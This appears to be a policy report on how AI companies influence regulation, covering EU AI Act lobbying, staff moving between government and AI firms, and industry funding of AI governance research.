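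Some companies also had very good information about the negotiations. In a paper dated October 13, Microsoft urged governments to regulate only the most capable models. Four days later, the press reported that negotiators were considering a special tier for them. Corporate Europe Observatory takes this as proof that Microsoft had inside knowledge. It probably did, though Google had made a similar suggestion in early September.

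### Home companies and national governments

The most serious threat to the rules came from France, Germany and Italy. In November 2023 they agreed on a joint paper supporting "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, as Reuters' *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023) reported. Under their proposal, developers would publish model cards, which describe what a model can do and where it fails, and would face no penalties at first. Parliament's negotiators had already walked out of a meeting over the three governments' opposition to regulating these models.

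France and Germany each had an AI company to protect. Mistral, a French start-up, had raised €105 million four weeks after its launch, and Germany's Aleph Alpha had raised $500 million. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral, helped organise a letter in which 150 European companies complained about the cost of complying with the European AI rules.

The joint paper said the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology. Microsoft had told the Commission the same thing in March, and OpenAI had said it before releasing ChatGPT. The governments could have taken the argument from American companies, but they also had their own reason to favor it. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, said Europe needed this approach "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide".

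Industrial policy therefore explains the three governments' resistance better than American lobbying does. Companies may still have influenced them, because a government that wants a national champion will naturally ask that company what it needs. The policy may not have served European industry, however. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, expected most European firms to build applications on American models. If he was right, lighter rules for models would leave more of the legal burden on European firms and less on OpenAI or Google.

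The negotiators reached a two-tier compromise in December 2023. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers can contest this presumption, and the Commission can add models below the threshold.

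A standard estimate of training computation multiplies the number of a model's parameters (its adjustable values) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) it learns from, then by six. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold of 10²⁵. In 2023, young companies could therefore grow a good deal before the heavier duties applied to them.

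France, Germany and Italy did not get their main demand, because the Act's duties are binding and fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, which is closer to what the three governments wanted.

### Drafting the code of practice

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as a voluntary tool, prepared by independent experts, that gives signatories a simpler way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that don't sign must show compliance another way.

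Thirteen experts began drafting the code in September 2024, and about 1,000 participants could comment, according to Euronews (2025). Developers could also attend special workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups. About half of the companies reportedly invited were American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, found that other participants mostly submitted questions through an online tool and voted on which ones the chairs should answer. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when officials said only minor changes were still possible.

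In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. That was true of the number of organisations, but not of the time they spent with the chairs. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the Act hadn't required the Commission to include civil society at all. It also makes sense to ask developers whether a proposed test is technically possible. But according to participants, officials didn't circulate the minutes of the workshops with developers, so nobody else could check what developers had said.

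The clearest sign of influence is a change between the second and third drafts. Google and Microsoft both argued, in identical wording, that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should move from the list of risks developers must assess to a list of risks they may choose to assess, and in the third draft it did. Other passages were also softened. For example, a duty to investigate the copyright status of other people's datasets became a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about it.

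The companies made specific requests and the text then changed to match, but the change on discrimination has another plausible explanation. The Act defines systemic risks as those specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and small models can discriminate too. The companies said the draft went beyond the Act, and the chairs may have accepted that legal argument. The evidence of influence is therefore moderate. The change is also a poor example of capture unless other laws against discrimination fail to cover the harm.

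Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also objected to the consultants the Commission had hired to help with the drafting. The lead firm, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award, and the think tank CEPS had Google, Meta and Microsoft as paying members. Insiders said the consultants mainly organised meetings and summarised comments. There is no evidence that any of them left things out of the summaries to help a client. The two groups took their objection to the European Ombudsman in June 2025, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

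That same month, Nemitz and Oueslati complained in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the Commission was again giving a few American companies privileged access as drafting neared its end. Outside opinion was more divided. Chatham House reports in *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) that some participants praised the process as inclusive but thought its speed and technical difficulty kept people out.

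The Commission published the final code on July 10, 2025. Its safety chapter asks developers of the most capable models to use independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, such as when they can't find a qualified one. Microsoft had wanted such experts left out of the Act in 2023, so the code partly reversed one of the industry's clearest successes. This counts against the claim by Birhane and colleagues that the code became weaker at every stage.

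The Commission lists 21 full signatories to the voluntary code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies can threaten not to sign a voluntary code, which gives them leverage they don't have over a law. One civil society participant told the investigators that the code would be "a joke" without the big developers' signatures, so the drafters had to offer them enough to get them to sign. Meta's top lobbyist had said the company would not sign without significant changes. Meta isn't on the list, which suggests that the drafters didn't give in to every threat.

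### Who writes the technical standards

For high-risk systems, the details come from technical standards. The Act requires a high-risk system to be suitably accurate, for example, but a standard has to define how to measure accuracy. A company that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies with the law. The joint committee that writes these standards, JTC 21, therefore decides much of what the Act means in practice.

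Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) found that 55% of the committee's members came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. One participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that consultants don't have to disclose their clients, so companies may have more representatives than the membership list shows. The same person called the process "so captured" that the standards could not reflect the spirit of the Act. This was one anonymous opinion, given while the Act was still under negotiation. The membership figures show that companies are in a position to influence the standards, but researchers would need drafts and votes to show that they did, and the committee's confidentiality rules make those hard to get.

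### What the digital omnibus changed

Late standards became the official reason for delaying part of the Act. In July 2025 the Commission told businesses asking for a delay that there wouldn't be one at that time, according to IAPP. On November 19 it proposed a delay as part of the "digital omnibus", a package of changes to several digital laws.

Parliament adopted the AI part of the package on June 16, 2026 and the Council on June 29, and it came into force on July 27 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* and Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The regulation took effect six days before the first high-risk duties would have started. It does not include the Commission's changes to data-protection law, which were proposed separately.

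| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start under the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside products such as machinery | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
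| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

The omnibus also gives a larger enforcement role to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, points out that the omnibus rolled back nothing already in force. So the delay affects how companies use AI in areas such as hiring and credit, but the rules for frontier models did not change.

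Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) compares the Commission's proposal with lobby papers. Two trade associations, CCIA and DigitalEurope, had asked for a delay until at least 12 months after standards or guidance were ready. Meta wanted implementation of the whole Act paused. DigitalEurope also wanted to abolish registration of AI systems, and the Commission proposed dropping it for systems that their makers judge not to be high-risk.

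Some of the matches are looser than the two groups imply. Google asked for the right to refuse people's requests for their own data when answering would take disproportionate effort, whereas the Commission's proposal dealt with people who abuse the right to ask. The groups acknowledge that insurers, rather than technology companies, seem to have been decisive in the proposal to relax limits on automated decisions. They also compare the companies' requests with the Commission's first proposal, not with the law that Parliament and the Council adopted.

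The trade associations got most of what they wanted on the delay, but with fixed dates that apply even if the standards are unfinished. Meta did not get the general pause it wanted. Parliament's explanation, reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, was that companies needed standards before they could comply. That reason is sensible, but it would be more convincing if the Commission had not listened so much to one side. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) counts 138 attendees at five workshops the Commission held while preparing the omnibus, with 114 representing companies and nine representing civil society.

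Industrial policy is again a strong rival explanation for the delay. In a September 2024 report for the Commission, former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi named the AI Act as a target for deregulation to make Europe more competitive. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, adopted that agenda. The Trump administration also pressed for a pause in the Act and threatened tariffs over EU fines on American technology companies. The administration's pressure isn't fully separate from the companies' own. According to LobbyControl, a senior Meta lobbyist said in February 2025 that the company would seek Trump's help when it felt EU rules discriminated against it. The industry's requests probably shaped the form of the delay, but the Commission might well have delayed the rules without them.

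### What the €151 million includes

The digital industry's declared spending on EU lobbying rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). The figures come from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which added up entries in the EU's transparency register. These totals cover lobbying on every subject and don't list AI separately. LobbyControl's June 2026 figure of €73 million is lower because it includes only the 23 technology companies and associations that declare at least €1 million each. Meta declares the most, at over €10 million.

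Organisations report their own lobbying spending once a year as a range, such as €500,000 to €599,999, and LobbyControl uses the lower number. Registration is legally voluntary, but EU commissioners and their close advisers may meet lobbyists only if they are registered. The Transparency Register's *Guidelines* define lobbying more broadly than US law does, and their definition includes publicity campaigns and commissioned research.

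There are exceptions for unplanned meetings and for answers to an institution's specific request for facts or expertise. OpenAI said that officials had asked for its 2022 comments, so it could have argued that the white paper fell under the second exception. That argument would have been weak, since the paper also recommended amendments.

LobbyControl thinks its totals are too low because companies under-report, but some entries in the register overstate spending. After LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory complained about suspicious entries in 2025, corrections added only €2.45 million to the register and removed more than €45 million. LobbyControl now excludes implausibly large entries before calculating its totals, so its current totals may still be too low.

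### Britain's delayed bill

Britain has no comparable law. The Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to regulate the few companies developing the most powerful models, but in government it has repeatedly delayed an AI bill. Birhane and colleagues list the delay among ways governments weaken oversight, but they don't connect it to a request from any company. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers were holding the bill back partly to stay aligned with the Trump administration.

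The delay suits companies that don't want binding rules, but the government also had this diplomatic reason for it. Until ministers publish a draft, researchers can't compare its text with what companies asked for.

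## Movement of staff between AI companies and government

A person who moves between an AI company and government can both give the government knowledge it badly needs and give the company a sympathetic official. Career records show who moved and when, but they seldom include the decisions that person made in office, which are needed to support a claim of influence.

### How a job move could change policy

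An official who hopes to work for a company may treat it leniently. If this were common, officials who later joined AI companies would have favoured those companies more often than other officials did, probably most often in their last months in office.

OpenAI announced on November 2, 2026 that it had hired Dan Driscoll, who had left his post as US Army secretary two months earlier. *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026) notes that Driscoll had pushed the Pentagon to buy commercial software instead of commissioning its own, which would help a company like OpenAI. But he also wanted cheap drones and less paperwork for drone makers, so the software policy looks like part of a general belief in modernisation. Showing that he favoured a future employer would require evidence that his decisions changed once he and OpenAI began talking,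 or that they helped OpenAI more than its rivals.

Hopes of a company job can also make officials stricter, because firms place more value on hiring tough and competent regulators. Ed deHaan and colleagues tested this in a 2015 study of lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Lawyers who later left for private law firms had mostly pursued their cases more aggressively, though those who joined firms in Washington showed signs of leniency.

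People who come from a company may bring its views into office. Sriram Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz before he became a White House AI adviser. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Desouza, 2026) includes a photograph of President Trump handing him a pen after signing the December 2025 order against state AI laws, an order the firm had wanted. But Trump may have hired him because they already agreed. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare how officials from companies and officials from elsewhere decide similar questions in similar posts.

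Former officials can also sell their connections. A company that hires someone for their connections should get more meetings or contracts afterward, and the benefit should shrink when that person's former colleagues leave office. The income of former Senate aides fell in this way in the lobbying study described earlier. Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, told Rogelberg that OpenAI hires significant officials to strengthen its relationship with government.

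Valuable connections can also come from family or from jobs at other companies. OpenAI hired Jessica Schumer to run policy across the US Northeast. She was a senior official under President Obama, but she came to OpenAI from Amazon and is the daughter of the Senate's Democratic leader (Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026)). OpenAI has also hired lobbyists from Meta, TikTok and Google, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry’s All-Out Influence Approach* (2026). Counts of the revolving door don't include moves between companies like these.

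### Why governments hire from companies anyway

Most people who have trained or tested a frontier model did so at a company. A government that refused to hire them would have to learn from public papers or ask the companies. Britain's AI Security Institute recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to lead its research. The institute probably could not have tested the newest models competently without people like him. Officials who have built such systems are also harder to mislead. Hiring from companies may therefore reduce information capture, even if it increases the risk of cultural capture.

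Governments struggle to hire AI specialists partly because they pay less than companies do. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) lists uncompetitive wages, slow hiring and low prestige as three barriers to recruiting them. The top salary on the standard US federal scale was $195,200 in 2025. Some of Anthropic's advertisements for research engineers that year offered $315,000 to $560,000, or 1.6 to 2.9 times as much, excluding equity. Britain's institute has advertised up to £145,000 for its most senior researchers, which is generous for the civil service but far below what a frontier company pays. The gap also makes a future company job more tempting to people already in government.

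The US government's Tech Force programme aims to hire 1,000 engineers and specialists for two years to improve the government's AI infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026). Companies including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia can nominate their own employees, and have promised to consider members for jobs afterwards. This is a cheap way to get skilled staff, but it means that an engineer who recommends which AI system an agency should buy may be hoping for a job with one of the sellers.

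### Cooling-off rules

US criminal law permanently bars former executive-branch officials from representing anyone before the government on a specific contract, investigation or lawsuit they worked on. Senior officials also can't lobby their old department for a year. Cabinet secretaries and a few others can't lobby their old department or top officials anywhere in the executive branch for two years. Officials negotiating for a job must stay out of matters that affect the prospective employer's finances.

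These rules limit contact but not advice, so from the first day at a company, a former official may tell its lobbyists whom to call and which argument will work. President Biden's ethics pledge barred appointees from giving some of this help for a year after they left government, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. The permanent ban doesn't cover general policy, so someone who wrote a national AI strategy can later lobby on it.

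In Britain, former ministers must seek advice on any job they take within two years of leaving office, and the government expects them not to lobby it during that time. Until October 2025 the advice came from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which could criticise an appointment but not stop it. The European Union limits lobbying by former commissioners for two years and by former senior officials for one, but member states set their own rules for national ministers.

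### Cases in both directions

The table lists some prominent moves. Paul Christiano led work at OpenAI on making models do what people intend, then became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). He joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. Dean Ball, a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, joined OpenAI to lead a team on frontier risks, jobs and the relationship between AI companies and government (The Next Web, 2026). Chris Liddell, a White House official in Trump's first term, joined Anthropic's board (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term*, 2026).

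| Person | Government role | Company role | Main rule that applied | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety, US AI Safety Institute, from April 2024 | OpenAI until 2021; OpenAI nonprofit board from September 2026 | Permanent US ban on specific cases he handled | Patel |
| Dean Ball | White House science office, 2025 | OpenAI from July 2026 | Same permanent ban | The Next Web |
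| Dan Driscoll | Army secretary until September 2026 | OpenAI from November 2026 | One-year limit on lobbying his old department | Rogelberg |
| Chris Liddell | Deputy White House chief of staff until January 2021 | Microsoft earlier; Anthropic board from February 2026 | Time limits had expired | Washington Examiner |
| Sriram Krishnan | White House AI adviser from 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz until 2024 | One-year limit on specific matters involving his old firm | Desouza, for the White House role |
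| Rishi Sunak | UK prime minister until July 2024 | Adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic from October 2025 | No lobbying of the UK government until July 2026 | ACOBA's advice letters |
| George Osborne | UK chancellor until July 2016 | OpenAI, announced December 2025 | Two-year limit had expired | Osborne's own announcement |
| Cédric O | French digital minister until May 2022 | Adviser to and shareholder in Mistral from 2023 | Three-year limit on lobbying former colleagues | Birhane and colleagues, for the Mistral role |

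A ban on contact may achieve little, as Cédric O's case shows. He could respect it and still advise Mistral on what to ask his former colleagues for. Sunak's limit on lobbying ended in July 2026, two years after he left office, so he may now lobby a government where many of the officials who once worked for him still serve.

Ball's published views already suited OpenAI reasonably well when it hired him. In 2025, he was arguing that technology companies were not the main danger in regulatory capture. His record therefore doesn't suggest that OpenAI bought his loyalty, and his earlier work in government can be explained without the promise of a job.

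Since joining OpenAI's board, Christiano has criticised the AI industry, including OpenAI, and called for a step that would be expensive for the company, which counts against simple loyalty to an employer. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the industry was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and he put that risk at 4% over the next year. By mid-November he put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), and said of AI companies' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now."

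Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reports criticism that AI companies recruit senior officials to influence regulation. Christiano's statements don't refute this, since a company may gain credibility with regulators by appointing a critic. But he sits on a committee that oversees OpenAI's safety, which is very different from lobbying.

### Investments held in office

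A financial stake in AI companies gives an official a conflict of interest even without a change of job. David Sacks, the White House's AI and cryptocurrency adviser until March 2026, sold some technology holdings, including shares in Amazon and Meta. But he and his firm, Craft Ventures, still had more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public (2025). He could gain while still in office if a policy raised the value of AI start-ups, whereas an official who hopes for a company job has to wait and may never get one.

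US law normally bars officials from working on matters that affect their investments, but the government can waive the rule. A March 2025 memo quoted in The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* let Sacks work on general policy for the digital asset industry, and a separate waiver later covered AI. The White House decided on the waiver for its own adviser. It had to consult the Office of Government Ethics, but outsiders could not tell whether the office had supported the waiver, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the waivers a sham.

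Sacks also held a temporary post limited to 130 days of work a year, and Senator Warren's office (2025) asked whether he had exceeded the limit. The day before Sacks stepped down, Trump announced that Sacks would co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, whose members include Marc Andreessen and Mark Zuckerberg (Revolving Door Project). Trump has since commissioned a report on AI risks from that council, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), so several people with large fortunes in AI will help advise him on those risks. Sacks favoured light regulation before he took the job, so his investments may not have changed any decision. His is still the clearest conflict of interest among these cases, and the easiest to prevent, since he could have sold the investments.

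### How testing institutes depend on companies

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and the government has since renamed it again. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic, whose models it had tested. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to run it, but replaced him with Chris Fall before he had finished the hiring paperwork (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Fall resigned in July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The acting head, Arvind Raman, was dean of engineering at Purdue University (NIST 2026). So its leaders have not come mainly from AI companies, and the more serious problem may be that none of them stays long enough to build authority with those companies.

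The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) relies on companies for access to their models. It signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*, and already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. All of this testing is voluntary, so a developer could offer less access after a damaging report, and staff who know this may soften their wording without being asked. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that the Commerce Department also describes the center as industry's "primary point of contact" in government. That role fits awkwardly with the center's job of finding faults in industry's products.

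The center has stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August. Company influence could explain the silence, but political pressure could explain it equally well. ABC News also reports that officials recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Not all companies want the center to be a weak tester. OpenAI, for example, has asked policymakers to give more money and support to the center, whose budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

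Britain's institute has more money but also tests models only with developers' agreement, because no British law obliges them to cooperate. The EU's AI Office is in a stronger position because, since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model and fine a developer that refuses. The office still needs skilled people to use that power, and it competes with the same companies to hire them.

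### The dispute over Horizon fellows

Philanthropists also place people in government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a US nonprofit, recruits people with technical knowledge and pays for them to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In October 2023 Politico reported that Horizon fellows were working on AI for influential members of Congress, with funding from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

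Critics told Politico that the network would steer Congress towards speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also saw a link to industry, because Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic and the licensing rules that some in the network favoured might have suited the leading companies. Horizon replied that it did not tell fellows what positions to take. The offices that host fellows choose and supervise them, and Congress has used scientists with outside funding since the 1970s. Two months later, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies were helping to fund another group of AI fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

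Horizon's reply addresses the charge that it gives orders, but a funder can have influence without doing so. People who believe AI could be catastrophic are more likely to apply, and a fellow who wants a career in AI safety may later need a job that the same funder pays for. Critics see the same incentive in officials who hope to join OpenAI. The critics are right that this is influence by another interest, but calling it industry capture would require evidence that fellows moved policy towards the companies, which the overlap in investments and friendships doesn't provide.

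### What a list of cases leaves out

The largest list is *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), which names 98 senior Biden officials who went on to AI companies or related firms. It was compiled by Revolving Door Project, a campaign group that wants future Democratic administrations to avoid hiring from the AI industry. OpenAI had hired 22 of the officials, Anthropic 14 and Meta nine, according to the group's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026). More than half went elsewhere, including to chipmakers, defence firms, consultancies and venture capital firms.

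The researchers searched for former officials who now work in AI, so their list includes only people who made that move. It doesn't show how many similar officials went to banks, universities or law firms. A US president fills about 4,000 political posts, and the 98 people on the list would be less than 2.5% of those appointees even if all of them had held such posts. The share could be far higher among officials who worked on AI policy, and that figure would be much more useful. Most of Biden's appointees had to find new jobs in January 2025 whatever they thought of AI companies, and the mass dismissals that followed also forced out career technical staff.

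News reports are no better for counting these moves. Birhane and colleagues found ten revolving-door cases in their 100 articles: six in the US, three in Britain and one in France. Four of the ten involved officials who held stakes in companies while in office. Reporters cover former prime ministers but not the junior analyst who leaves a testing institute for a company whose model she has just evaluated. The analyst may know more that is useful to the company.

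A better method is to follow everyone who held a particular post. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* did this for 27 former chief AI officers of US agencies and found that the job mostly reinforced the careers they already had. But chief AI officers mainly oversee how their own agencies use AI, so the result may not hold for people who test frontier models or draft rules for them.

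## Who pays for research on AI governance

An official who doubts advice from an AI company, or from a colleague who used to work there, can ask a university, think tank or nonprofit instead. But many of these organizations also take money from AI companies, or from people whose wealth depends on those companies.

People who argue about this money often confuse three findings. A funding tie means only that a researcher took the money. A difference in conclusions means that researchers with ties report different results from researchers without them. A difference caused by funding means that the results would have been different without the money. Studies of technology research have found many ties, but they provide much less evidence on whether conclusions differ and almost none on whether funding causes the difference.

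### What companies give academics

Companies give research grants and gifts, and fund PhD places. Some also offer joint posts, in which a scholar draws a high company salary but publishes under a university's name, as Birhane and colleagues describe. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) reports that the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto, got about a third of its money from industry and had a Google vice president on its faculty.

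Donated computing can be worth more than cash to people who study large models. In October 2026 Nvidia promised computing that it valued at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). That is $50 million a year, more than most AI safety foundations gave in 2025, though the computing probably costs Nvidia less than that.

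Companies also sponsor the conferences where academics discuss AI's harms. Large technology companies sponsored FAccT, a conference on the social effects of algorithms, in each of its first three years. At NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, all but one of the ethics workshops between 2015 and 2019 had an organiser with current or recent ties to a large technology company. The organisers of the remaining workshop included the heads of AI from four big banks.

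Control of data may matter more than any of these gifts. Developers hold the records of how people use their models and what goes wrong, while outsiders mostly work with public incidents and old chat logs. Even researchers who take no company money need a company's permission to study its records. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) compares this situation to a world in which only oil companies had data on how fossil fuels affect the climate.

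### How common the ties are

Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for funding from any of 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They could establish the funding of 149 professors, and 77 of these (52%) had received a grant or award from at least one of the companies.

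Abdalla and Abdalla found that 19 of 33 professors (58%) who had published on AI ethics between January 2015 and April 2020 had received funding from large tech companies. When they also counted PhD funding and past jobs, 32 of the 33 (97%) had a tie to these companies. This second definition is very broad, and would include a professor who spent one summer as a Microsoft intern 20 years ago.

Another 16 ethics researchers had published too little about their funding to classify, so the true share with direct company funding could be anywhere from 39% to 71%. Among all AI professors with known funding, the share was also 58%, so companies do not seem to have singled out people who wrote about ethics. These figures are dated, since they were collected before ChatGPT existed.

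The share with company funding is much lower among papers than among people. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) searched the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Public agencies and nonprofits supported about 51% of the papers from 2018 to 2022. The two studies are compatible, because a professor with one Google grant may write most of her papers without it. Acknowledgements also miss a good deal of company funding, because a paper written entirely by Google's staff may not list any funder.

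The most careful recent count of researchers' ties to industry covers social media research, not AI. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It found that 49% had an author who had worked for, taken money from or collaborated with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft recently enough that the journal's rules called for disclosure. Only 20% of the papers themselves showed any link to industry. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had one of these ties.

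Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had a tie to a company, and the top tenth accounted for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration. But almost all authors with six or more of these papers had a tie. About a third of the academic editors who handled the papers also had one, and none of the published papers disclosed an editor's tie.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that only one paper in five had no industry tie among its authors, editors or reviewers. That figure is less certain than the 49%, because they had to estimate anonymous reviewers' ties from those of 82 named reviewers. The definition of a tie is also broad here, since co-writing one paper with a Google employee counts. But editors' CVs revealed far more company funding than public records did, so the search probably missed many authors' grants. Staying clear of industry is hard even for these researchers. Two of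 the four disclose that they belong to a university centre that has received money and computing credits from Microsoft.

### What company researchers study and leave out

If companies influence AI research, the effect might appear first in the choice of subject. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared generative AI papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Of the 9,439 papers it collected from January 2020 to March 2025, it classed 1,178 as safety and reliability research. It divided credit for joint papers among the institutions that wrote them.

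Companies devoted 16% of their papers to safety and reliability, compared with 12% for universities. Their papers were also cited more, with an average of 78 citations against 22. But company safety work focused mostly on training models to behave as intended and testing them before release, while research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities.

Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for subjects that matter once people are using a model. The table gives their counts, with rates calculated from the totals of 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers.

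| Subject | Company papers | University papers | Per 1,000 company papers | Per 1,000 university papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 16 | 8 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 | 53 | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 6 | 10 |
| Disclosure, audits and standards | 7 | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
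| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect these risks, which are the subject of only 4% of company papers. But the share for university papers is only 6%, so company incentives can't explain most of the neglect. Academics may neglect these risks because they lack data. A keyword search also misses papers that describe the same risks in other words.

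Companies wrote about errors at twice the rate universities did, and about misinformation at a third of the universities' rate. This roughly fits their commercial incentives, because customers will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes, while misinformation mostly harms other people. The numbers are small, though, and company staff may leave medical research to people with access to hospitals.

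Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk, but they didn't test either explanation. They also compared authors' employers, not their funders. A Stanford professor with a Google grant counts as a university author, so the study can't show how company funding affects academic work.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues found a similar pattern in social media research. Industry ties were unusually common in papers on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in papers on how platforms shape what spreads. This pattern would suit a company that wanted to blame users rather than its product. The same pattern would also appear if companies funded the researchers who needed their help, or if critics of platform design never applied for funding.

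### From a tie to a biased result

There is better evidence from medicine and nutrition on how funding relates to researchers' conclusions. Studies funded by drug and device makers routinely report that treatments work better than other studies do, and reviewers funded by the soda industry are much more likely to find no clear link between sugar and obesity. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues expect the same pattern in technology research. None of the AI studies above shows this pattern, because they counted industry ties and research topics and did not compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded researchers.

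Researchers can tilt a result without faking anything. In one study of well-being, Meta's staff accepted a benefit as real if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time. A later collaboration on the 2020 US election found that people who left Facebook were slightly less likely to vote for Donald Trump. Chance would produce an effect that large 1.5% of the time, or 7.6% after a correction for having tested many outcomes, and the researchers treated it as not significant. It would have met the well-being study's 10% threshold. A company that can design studies in private and publish the ones it likes has many opportunities to choose standards that suit it. These two studies don't prove that Meta did so, because the correction was good practice and different teams ran them.

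A company can also shift the balance of a research literature without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 100 researchers each publish one paper a year, and half of them think a product is harmful. The company funds 20 of those who don't, which lets each of them publish three papers a year. The next year, the group publishes 90 papers finding no harm and 50 finding harm, so the share finding no harm rises from 50% to 64%. Philosophers of science call this industrial selection. Every researcher is sincere and would have written the same things for another funder, so comparing their opinions before and after the grants would not reveal the funding's effect.

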